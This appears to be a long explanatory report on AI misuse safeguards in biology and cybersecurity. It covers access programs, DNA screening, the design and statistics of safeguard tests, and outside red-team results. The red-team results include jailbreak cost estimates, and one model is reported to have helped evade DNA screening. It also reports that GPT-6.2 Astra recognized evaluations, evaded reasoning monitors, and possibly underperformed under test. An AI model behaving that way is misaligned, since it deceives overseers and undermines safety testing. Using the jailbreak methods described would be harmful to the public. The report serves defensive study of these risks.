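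Google DeepMind's commitments are mostly partnerships. Hindustan Times reports that the company is working with the drug developer Isomorphic Labs on a program to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Google DeepMind has also said it will look to give a new British laboratory trusted access to Gemini and its specialized science models. That is a weaker promise than OpenAI's published application route or Anthropic's verification program.

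OpenAI offers broader access than Anthropic for biology, because it publishes terms for ordinary research organizations and accepts biodefense applicants worldwide. Anthropic still gives verified individuals more access for security work. If OpenAI published completion rates for biology like those it published for Daybreak, they would show how much difference approval makes in practice.

### Restricting the most hazardous data

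Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling some biological data before anyone trains a model on it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
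| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to cross between species | Accredited identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as transmissibility and virulence | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance and the tightest monitoring |

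In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and can take out only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way with health records. The check would also stop researchers from exporting the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data.

The argument starts from evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left out certain viral data, and both models then performed worse on related virus tasks. Some of the proposal's authors found in other work that Evo 2 improved when given data of the excluded kind. Leaving data out of one model therefore offers limited protection if the data remain public. Pathogen data are also easier to control than computing power, which is widely available, because producing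 the data is expensive and requires expertise. If the dangerous data were secure, developers could release open models with less worry about what others might add to them.

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls of some kind at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. But open data has driven much of the progress in this field. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that scientists had deposited in a public archive, and vaccine developers could start work as soon as Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 genome. Open data also lets other researchers check results.

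Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, so they leave most data unrestricted and would lift the controls on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They also want decisions on a guaranteed timeline and a right of appeal, because NIH committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and scientists find their decisions difficult or impossible to challenge. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government grantees.

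The more serious doubt is whether the proposal restricts the right data. Its upper levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, controls on the measurements would achieve less. The proposal also covers only new data, so sequences already in public databases would stay there.

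The case for access controls is stronger for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where there is little data and the possible harm is extreme, than for BDL-1. BDL-1 could include new sequences from tomato viruses, and even light controls would create paperwork for many people in order to withhold information that largely resembles what is already public.

### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that screen DNA orders compare the sequence with known sequences of concern and check that the customer is a legitimate user. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while another customer who looks harmless may not.

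Comparing sequences with known ones works less well for designs that don't closely resemble anything in nature. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an anonymous research summary and so a weak source, describes a Microsoft project that found AI-designed proteins could evade existing screening. It reports that a software update raised detection to about 97%. Fourth Eon is trying to address this gap by screening sequences for their function. Google DeepMind has demonstrated SynthID Bio, which embeds a watermark in designed proteins. A watermark may help trace a protein made with a cooperating company's tool, but an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one.

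DNA screening and a chatbot's safeguards can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Someone with an open-weight model faces no refusals, but if they need to order DNA, the supplier can still turn them away. A state laboratory that makes its own DNA bypasses this screening, so limits on what a closed model will explain may matter more there. The safeguards also protect the screening, because a model that can help a customer disguise an order weakens the supplier's check. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening makes this a practical concern.

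The two checks could also share information. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends examining design tools' logs before DNA synthesis. A supplier could then see how a customer arrived at an unfamiliar sequence, though customers with trade secrets would object.

US law did not require universal screening of DNA synthesis as of early November 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter asking for a law that would make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to Hindustan Times. The letter covers companies that sell DNA and manufacturers of DNA synthesis machines, since a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need a supplier. A universal rule matters because a customer refused by one company can otherwise try another that doesn't screen. This argument holds even though AI companies have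 a commercial interest in controls that apply to others.

### Why RAND recommends nine measures

In August, the research organization RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the strategy's nine measures as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers.

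Steph Guerra, the lead author, argues that an attacker could get around any single measure, so a defense needs several along the path from idea to weapon. AI might help an attacker do something they couldn't do before, evade controls on materials, or design something new. A chatbot's refusals mainly limit the new abilities an attacker can gain, and DNA screening mainly makes it harder to evade controls on materials. Novel designs may come from a specialized tool that neither control covers. Even a measure that fails can delay the attacker and create another opportunity to detect them.

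The benefit of combining access controls depends on whether they fail for different reasons, as it does with a model's refusals and classifiers. Suppose three controls each independently stop 80% of attackers. Only 0.8% get past all three. But if one attacker in ten has genuine institutional credentials that satisfy every control, and the controls still work independently on the rest, about 10.7% get through. Checks on model access, data access and DNA orders all rely partly on the applicant's institution, so a state-backed laboratory could pass all three.

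A virologist could face separate reviews to use an AI model, obtain data and order DNA. A single shared approval would save her a lot of time, but one mistaken approval would then give someone access to all three. A reasonable compromise would be to share proof of identity, which rarely changes, across the reviews and judge each use separately.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Its funding consists of £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind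 Biodefense. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

The companies are therefore contributing mostly services, whose value depends on whether the lab needs that much model use. The lab will still have to pay scientists and run experiments. A separate £65 million will go to biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge when the article was published.

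The lab's most useful role in verified access could be as a trusted intermediary. A government-backed institution can vet a project and supervise its use of a restricted model, which would help groups that lack the staff to meet a developer's access requirements on their own. The announced plans include partnerships with universities and industry but don't establish such a service.

### Three hard cases

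A university virologist with three students and no corporate contract can't use OpenAI's Special Access Program. She could apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research, but she would need authority to act for her university, and few professors can commit a university to cover a company's legal costs. The university's lawyers would have to accept that liability to get access for one small laboratory. Cheaper access is easy to get from Anthropic, whose *Team plan for scientists terms* let lead researchers at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes apply for free standard seats. But in August Anthropic still limited biologists on this plan to Opus. Her best option may be for the university to apply to OpenAI once on behalf of all its laboratories.

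A community laboratory, where members of the public pay to do experiments, has a weaker case for verified access. Its members are not employees, and it may have no accreditation or biosafety committee. A developer would be right to refuse it detailed help with dangerous viruses. Most community laboratories don't need that help, because they teach basic techniques with harmless organisms. They would benefit more if default filters mistakenly blocked fewer ordinary biology requests than they would from a new verification program.

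The refusal is hardest to justify for a public health team abroad during an outbreak. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applicants worldwide, and OpenAI has given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, whose vaccine work covers the Ebola outbreak that was under way in May, but OpenAI's government route is for US and allied partners. Foreign teams that use Anthropic's models could also lose access in the middle of an emergency through no fault of their own. DIGIT reports that US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls after several weeks, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organizations, according to ERP Today.

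Developers could adopt an outbreak exemption like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data. It should cover diagnosis, treatment and vaccine work on the circulating pathogen, and exclude attempts to make the pathogen more dangerous. Developers could vet national public health laboratories in advance and keep their accounts inactive until an outbreak begins, so that teams don't have to prove their identity while patients are arriving.

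## What a test of safeguards measures

Refusals, classifiers and identity checks are useful only if they still work when someone tries to get around them. Four kinds of examination provide evidence of whether they do, and people often call all four "safety testing".

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers use the result to decide whether a model has reached a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. A *safeguard test* measures whether the safeguards block harmful help and allow legitimate help. The two subjects are separate enough that another Forum technical report, on capability assessments, does not cover how to test safeguards.

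In a *bug bounty*, a developer invites outsiders to attack its product and pays those who report a method that works. In an *audit* of procedures, reviewers examine the company, for example by checking whether staff look at flagged accounts. (Evaluators also test for bad conduct by the model itself, such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, but that concerns misalignment more than misuse.)

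In this hypothetical example, a developer is about to release to the public a model that could help with work on dangerous viruses. All the figures here are invented.

| Test | What the testers do | Result for the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Ask hard virology questions with the safeguards removed | It gets 60% right, against 22% for experts, which puts it over the developer's threshold |
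| Safeguard test | Send 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate requests to the finished product | It answers 3 harmful requests and blocks 20 legitimate ones, within the developer's limits |
| Bug bounty | Attack the product in any way they like, for a prize | In the third week, somebody finds a method that works on most harmful virology requests |
| Audit of procedures | Read the company's records and interview its staff | Flagged accounts wait five weeks for a review that company policy promises within two days |

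The product passes the safeguard test but fails the bounty because the testers sent a fixed list of requests, while the bounty hunters could choose their own approach and keep trying. The audit would have found the same delay even if the model had refused every harmful request. The safeguards matter because the model's capability score is high, but that score is not evidence against them. A much weaker model could answer 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests and still be safe to release if its answers were useless.

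A bounty is a poor way to estimate how often a safeguard fails, because participants report their successes but seldom count their failed attempts. Some developers do record the total effort. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's bounty for its early classifiers, according to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*. A bounty that turns up nothing may mean the safeguard is strong, or that the prize was too small to attract skilled testers.

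### Several versions of one model

If a tester sends a dangerous question through the ordinary app and gets nothing useful back, she can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to share it, or wrote an answer that a classifier blocked. Testers therefore ask for several versions of the same model.

Testing a model with all safeguards removed shows what information it can provide. Refusals come from training, so to remove them the developer has to supply a version of the model without that training. Testing with the classifiers off but the refusals intact shows how often the model itself refuses. Testing the full production version shows what a customer would get and which legitimate requests the safeguards block.

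A developer can compare versions to find out which layer needs work. The Daybreak Blue results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, suggested that the model's trained refusals needed work rather than its filters.

Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time attacking the model, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring account bans separately from other safeguards. In the main test, testers keep their accounts. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, which measures how long they spend evading safeguards. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and its results determine how much time each ban should add.

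Some testers also get advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. Shah and colleagues suggest telling testers exactly how the safeguards work, or setting the safeguards to block less. These advantages are meant to offset the effort of a real attacker, who may put in far more than a test team can. But a break under these conditions doesn't prove that the product on sale would have failed, so a report on the test has to state what help the testers had.

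### When two layers fail together

Testing layers separately can't show how well they work in combination. The share of attacks that gets past both a model and its classifier is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(classifier misses, given that the model fails)

If the model fails to refuse 2% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%, then 0.1% of attacks get past both when the failures are unrelated, and 2% do when the classifier misses every attack the model fails to refuse. Testing the model and the classifier separately would give the same results in both cases, even though twenty times as many attacks get past both in the second.

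Testers can settle the question by running the same attacks with the classifiers off and then on. The second success rate divided by the first is the last term in the formula. According to Dark Reading, jailbreaks in Anthropic's early tests succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. If both versions faced the same attacks, the classifiers missed about 5% of those that would have succeeded without them.

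That ratio may not hold for a model with stronger refusals. When 86% of attacks get past the model, most of them are probably crude and easy for a classifier to catch. The classifier may miss a larger share when only 2% get past, because those are the most skilful attacks. A developer that improves its model's refusals should therefore test the model and classifier together again instead of multiplying the new refusal rate by the old classifier figure.

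The test also has to be large enough. With 100 attacks, a product that lets 2% through would stop all of them about 13% of the time, and would then look the same as the product that lets 0.1% through.

### What testers count

The most common measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, but the figure depends on what testers divide by. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, and 26% of the people did so at least once. The rate per message is better for comparing models, while the rate per person is closer to what a developer needs to know about its users.

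The choice of requests matters as much. A model may reliably refuse plain questions but do much worse when someone disguises them. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them had lower safety scores under attack than in ordinary testing. It calls this difference the Resilience Gap.

Other measures estimate how much effort a break takes. The safety case uses testers' time, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, uses money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how the group builds candidate jailbreaks out of known components, tries 1,000 random combinations on each model, and estimates what an attacker using the same tools would spend to find one that works. In simplified form:

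expected cost = cost of trying one candidate / share of candidates that work

If each candidate costs $5 to try and one in 50 works, an attacker should expect to spend about $250. The real calculation also corrects for redundant candidates. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can compare $250 with what a criminal or a state could afford. But the estimate applies only to attackers who search in this way. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the figures describe low-effort attackers, and that skilled ones would probably find more ways around the safeguards. The estimate also doesn't show how many attackers the price would deter. Shah and colleagues note that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

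Breadth is how many different requests a single technique works on. CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. FAR.AI uses a stricter test within a single field, where a technique is universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests. A technique that works on 70% would not count, although it might be all an attacker needs.

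How much breadth matters depends on the attack. If an attacker needs help with ten separate steps and his technique has a 75% chance of working on each, he has only about a 6% chance of getting all ten answers on the first try. He could try again, but each extra attempt raises the chance that monitoring detects him. Breadth matters less to someone who needs a single exploit, because he can do all his damage with a technique that works only once.

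A break also matters less if the answer is poor. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI judges an answer's usefulness by what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, but with working code the user only has to direct it at a target. Graders score the request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They also score the conversation as a whole, so they treat three partial answers that add up to a working tool as if the model had supplied the tool in one answer.

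Under this system, an output's severity rating depends on the request. A working scanner is rated medium if the user asked to check his own code and critical if he named somebody else's system. This approach makes sense for judging whether the model responded appropriately, but it is less useful for judging danger, because an attacker can leave out the target's name and receive the same scanner.

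Other scores measure how much prohibited content a model outputs. The security company 0DIN combines such scores to rate jailbreaks from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). This kind of rating is easier to automate than an expert's judgment, but it doesn't directly measure how much more an attacker could do with the content.

The same test should also measure false blocks. BioTIER, by Oathout and colleagues, counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and includes four versions of each topic to check that the model's caution rises with the risk. Deliberate false blocks also affect what testers should count as a break. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many low-risk requests and some harmless ones, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A user who gets one of those harmless requests answered has bypassed the classifier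 but gained nothing harmful. Counting that as a break would penalize Anthropic for being cautious.

### Grading a single jailbreak

These measures apply to a whole product, but developers and governments also have to judge individual jailbreaks, sometimes quickly. In June 2026, days after Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow cybersecurity purpose, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to assess such reports, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing.

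Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, once Fable 5 was available again. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What raises or lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Highest if it gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
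| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Highest if it is already public, zero if finding it takes specialists months |

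The four scores add up to an initial level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the initial level, for instance when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month would rate as serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak with the same result would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

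Measuring against current tools follows the same logic as uplift, but it makes each rating depend on other developers' safeguards. A developer could call a jailbreak harmless because a rival's model gives the same help more freely, and the rival could say the same. Both ratings would be correct under the scale, and neither company would have much reason to fix anything. People applying the scale would also have to agree on which alternatives an attacker has.

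Adding the scores is another weakness, because a secret, hard-to-use technique that gives experts one devastating result could get the same total as a public one that gives a small advantage at many tasks. Anthropic anticipates this and lets assessors raise the level for a severe result, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Ratings of the most dangerous cases may therefore depend more on judgment than on the formula.

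Scoring discoverability involves guesswork too. The score is also zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, but nobody can be sure that a second person hasn't found it. The scale covers only cybersecurity. Biology would need different tests of capability gain, because assessors there have no equivalent of running a scanner to see whether a flaw is already detectable.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, has since released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores jailbreaks from zero to three on four comparable axes. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. An outsider who has only the public product can't check that, which is another reason to give testers a version without safeguards.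 The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, that chance is 4.9%. A true success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a large number of attempts *n* all fail, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no success.

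An attack success rate just under 1% isn't safe against someone who can keep trying. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer bans each account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10% per account. The same clean test result is therefore much more reassuring for a product that limits attempts than for one that doesn't.

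Testers who find nothing can also use this arithmetic to put a lower limit on the cost of a break. If 1,000 random candidates fail, the share that works is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try at least 334 on average. At the invented price of $5 each, that would cost about $1,670. Timm and colleagues likewise give a statistical lower bound for models on which they found no universal jailbreak. They add that the real cost could be far higher, or that no such jailbreak may exist.

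All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten techniques, each tried in 30 slightly different wordings, and that all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The testers would then have only ten independent observations, and the 95% limit on the share of techniques that work would be 26% instead of 1%. A report that gives the number of attempts but not the number of distinct techniques can make a test look far more thorough than it was.

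### Attackers who learn, and results that expire

The assumption fails more seriously when an attacker learns from failed attempts. Suppose a lock has four dials of ten digits each. Each random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, so 300 guesses would all fail about 97% of the time. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone who listens for the clicks can open the lock in at most 40 tries. A test using random guesses would accurately measure the chance that random guessing succeeds, but it would reveal almost nothing about the listener's chance.

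A safeguard has the same problem if the responses to failed attempts show attackers how close they came. The chance of success then rises from one attempt to the next, so no single value of *p* describes it. Timm and colleagues exclude methods that adapt to a model's responses from their first set of tests, because such methods are often more complex and expensive. On the two models where either approach found any universal jailbreaks, combinations that experts chose yielded roughly ten times as many as random search did, even though the combinations were not adapted to a particular model.

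Gray Swan's competition also suggests that some attempts are much more likely to succeed than others. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 160 would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet almost three-quarters of them never succeeded. Many presumably gave up after a few tries, but differences in skill and persistence probably explain much of the rest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

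Testers can respond by hiring skilled attackers, giving them time to learn, and reporting how many hours they worked without success. Reporting that four experts failed in 200 hours is often more honest than reporting a rate. But a developer can infer little from that result about whether a fifth expert with a different idea would succeed, or an attacker with 2,000 hours. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations about settings other than the ones tested.

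A clean result also applies only to the product that the testers attacked. SecureBio's repeat tests of refusal rates showed how quickly a product can change, and Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback. Loosening a threshold to reduce false blocks for biologists may also let through an attack that previously failed. A developer may also fix a break soon after testers report it. A report should therefore give the date, model version and classifier settings, and the developer should repeat at least part of the test after changing the model or the settings. Even if the developer changes nothing, attackers will keep inventing techniques, and the old result covers only those the testers tried.

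## What outside testers have found

A product can block every harmful request in a test even when one of its layers of protection has almost stopped working. SecureBio found this fault in GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks before OpenAI released the model.

### A missing layer in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and tested several versions of the same underlying model. One had its biology classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and three had the full protections of the finished product. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

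In one of the tests, an AI agent is asked to get a DNA order past suppliers' screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request in pre-release testing, even with their classifiers off. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. The swap reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio warns that the same help could be used with a harmful sequence.

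SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the new model refused every test request even with its classifiers off. The versions with production safeguards blocked every request throughout the testing, because the classifiers stopped those the early model would have answered. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

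With all biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% at evading DNA screening, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. A capability evaluation would therefore not have revealed that the newer model had almost stopped refusing the task. A test of the finished product would not have revealed this either, because the product would have blocked the request whether or not the model refused.

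Because the model did not refuse these requests, the classifiers were the only protection, and almost any jailbreak that got past them would also have got an answer from the model.

SecureBio also points out that a developer may disable classifiers for trusted users. OpenAI's programs for biology institutions already give approved researchers more detailed answers. If OpenAI did this by switching classifiers off, the model's own refusals would be the main obstacle to someone misusing an approved account.

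SecureBio confirmed the fix with the same test that had exposed the fault, so the perfect score doesn't show how the updated model handles other dangerous requests. It also can't show whether the fix hinders legitimate users, such as DNA-screening companies that study how orders evade detection so they can prevent it.

### OpenAI's own findings on the model

OpenAI found a related problem itself and disclosed it in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release. The company had changed how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". thezvi quotes the passage and praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly, but says the changes only partly solved the problem.

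This may or may not be the fault SecureBio reported. OpenAI described jailbreaks on high-risk requests in general, while SecureBio measured refusals of one kind of request. A single change in training could have caused both problems. OpenAI might therefore have already known about the weakness, although the order of events suggests SecureBio's report at least sped up the fix.

A new model can evidently lose protections that its predecessor had. Only eleven weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported that it responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red-teamers, and did not refuse more harmless requests except in biology, where it refused slightly more.

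OpenAI disclosed two other results that affect how much tests of this model can prove. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing an evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model refuses more often when it recognizes a test, it will appear safer in testing than it is when customers use it.

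thezvi suspects that something like this affected the capability results, and that the model performed below its real ability for SecureBio and in some of AISI's work. This is a guess, because scores also rise and fall between versions for ordinary reasons. It doesn't explain away the missing refusals in any case. A model that behaved more cautiously under test would have refused more of SecureBio's requests, not almost none of them.

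The outside capability tests also produced conflicting results. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. Sequitur found large improvements, according to thezvi, whereas SecureBio found gains on some biology tests and losses on others. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on Sequitur's test would be worrying. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so a high score would be better evidence of what the model could do for a state laboratory than for a person working alone.

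### Four flagship models under the same attacks

SecureBio could examine one model layer by layer because OpenAI gave it special versions. FAR.AI instead attacked several companies' finished products through their commercial APIs. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues published results for four flagship models. Besides the 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak components, they tested each model with another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

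The test had 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, explosive weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed to make sure they had little legitimate use, and the other half had an obviously harmful purpose. The table shows how many combinations passed FAR.AI's 75% mark for a universal jailbreak in at least one field.

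| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Almost anyone could afford $58 or $278. Timm and colleagues estimate that the strongest models cost more than a hundred times as much to break as the weakest, using lower bounds for the two they could not break. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can therefore move to another company's model.

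FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the difference between the companies extended beyond a single version. The test settings gave Claude and GPT no advantage. The researchers ran Gemini and Grok at their highest level of reasoning, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level.

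Expert knowledge made attacks much more efficient. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Both methods did best against the same models in the same fields, so the red-teamer had mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that random search had already exposed. All 500 of the expert combinations came from one person, and another expert might have done better or worse.

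The totals obscure a large improvement in biology. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse.

That zero may understate how many attacks on Grok succeeded, because the automated grading missed many successful attacks. An answer counted as a break only if three automated checks found it compliant, relevant and detailed enough. When FAR.AI's staff labeled 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated system had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology.

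If the system missed a third of successes at random, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses were probably not spread that evenly, since ten techniques did qualify on Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI probably still undercounted successes, especially in biology. The staff who labeled the answers were also specialists in red-teaming, not in biology or weapons, so they could judge whether an answer was specific and consistent, but not whether it would have worked.

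Timm and colleagues used these attacks to define the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks. The researchers accept that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but a model that fails it lacks defenses that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. The researchers recommend several independent filters, covering the request, the model's reasoning and its answer.

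This is a sensible minimum because no company can plausibly claim that publicly known attacks were unforeseeable. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would withstand a determined attacker who adapts to its responses. The main results also leave out false blocks, which were a problem for Claude Fable 5 when FAR.AI tested it in July. Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards in August, so the July result doesn't show whether the looser version is equally resistant.

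FAR.AI privately gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts of example attacks. It plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out, which should show whether Google and xAI have closed the gaps.

### What open models answer in cybersecurity

Making a closed model's safeguards hard to break matters less if an attacker can download another model that seldom refuses. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI sent 1,849 cybersecurity prompts to six models. The prompts, written by people, covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

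The most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or at most 18 answers. Scale doesn't name the models in its summary, so it's unclear whether the two best are the Claude and GPT models that FAR.AI couldn't break.

Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain an ordinary tool such as a port scanner, which finds the open entry points on a network. The developer who asked loses help, and an attacker can ask a more permissive model. They are right about common tools, but their argument is weaker for advanced exploits, because the 44% measures how often the open model gave an actionable answer, not how good the answer was. If the strongest closed models are still several months ahead in skill, their refusals can withhold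 help that the open model can't yet provide.

There are enough prompts to distinguish models with such different scores, but too few to show that a model has no weaknesses. Eight capabilities and 20 tactics make 160 pairings, with about 12 prompts for each if Scale divided the prompts evenly. A model that gave no harmful answers to 12 independent prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as 22% for that pairing, at 95% confidence.

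Each of Scale's prompts was also a single message. Oathout and colleagues advise developers to test a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use models this way, and to have security experts judge what it builds. FAR.AI did not test agents either. An attacker could therefore get more out of a model than Scale and FAR.AI did in their tests, for instance by having it correct its own code until it works.

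### Government testers with inside access

Government testers have seen much more closely how safeguards work. AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received models with some guardrails removed and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. It could read the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI disabled account bans during the tests and could switch off individual protections to let AISI examine the rest.

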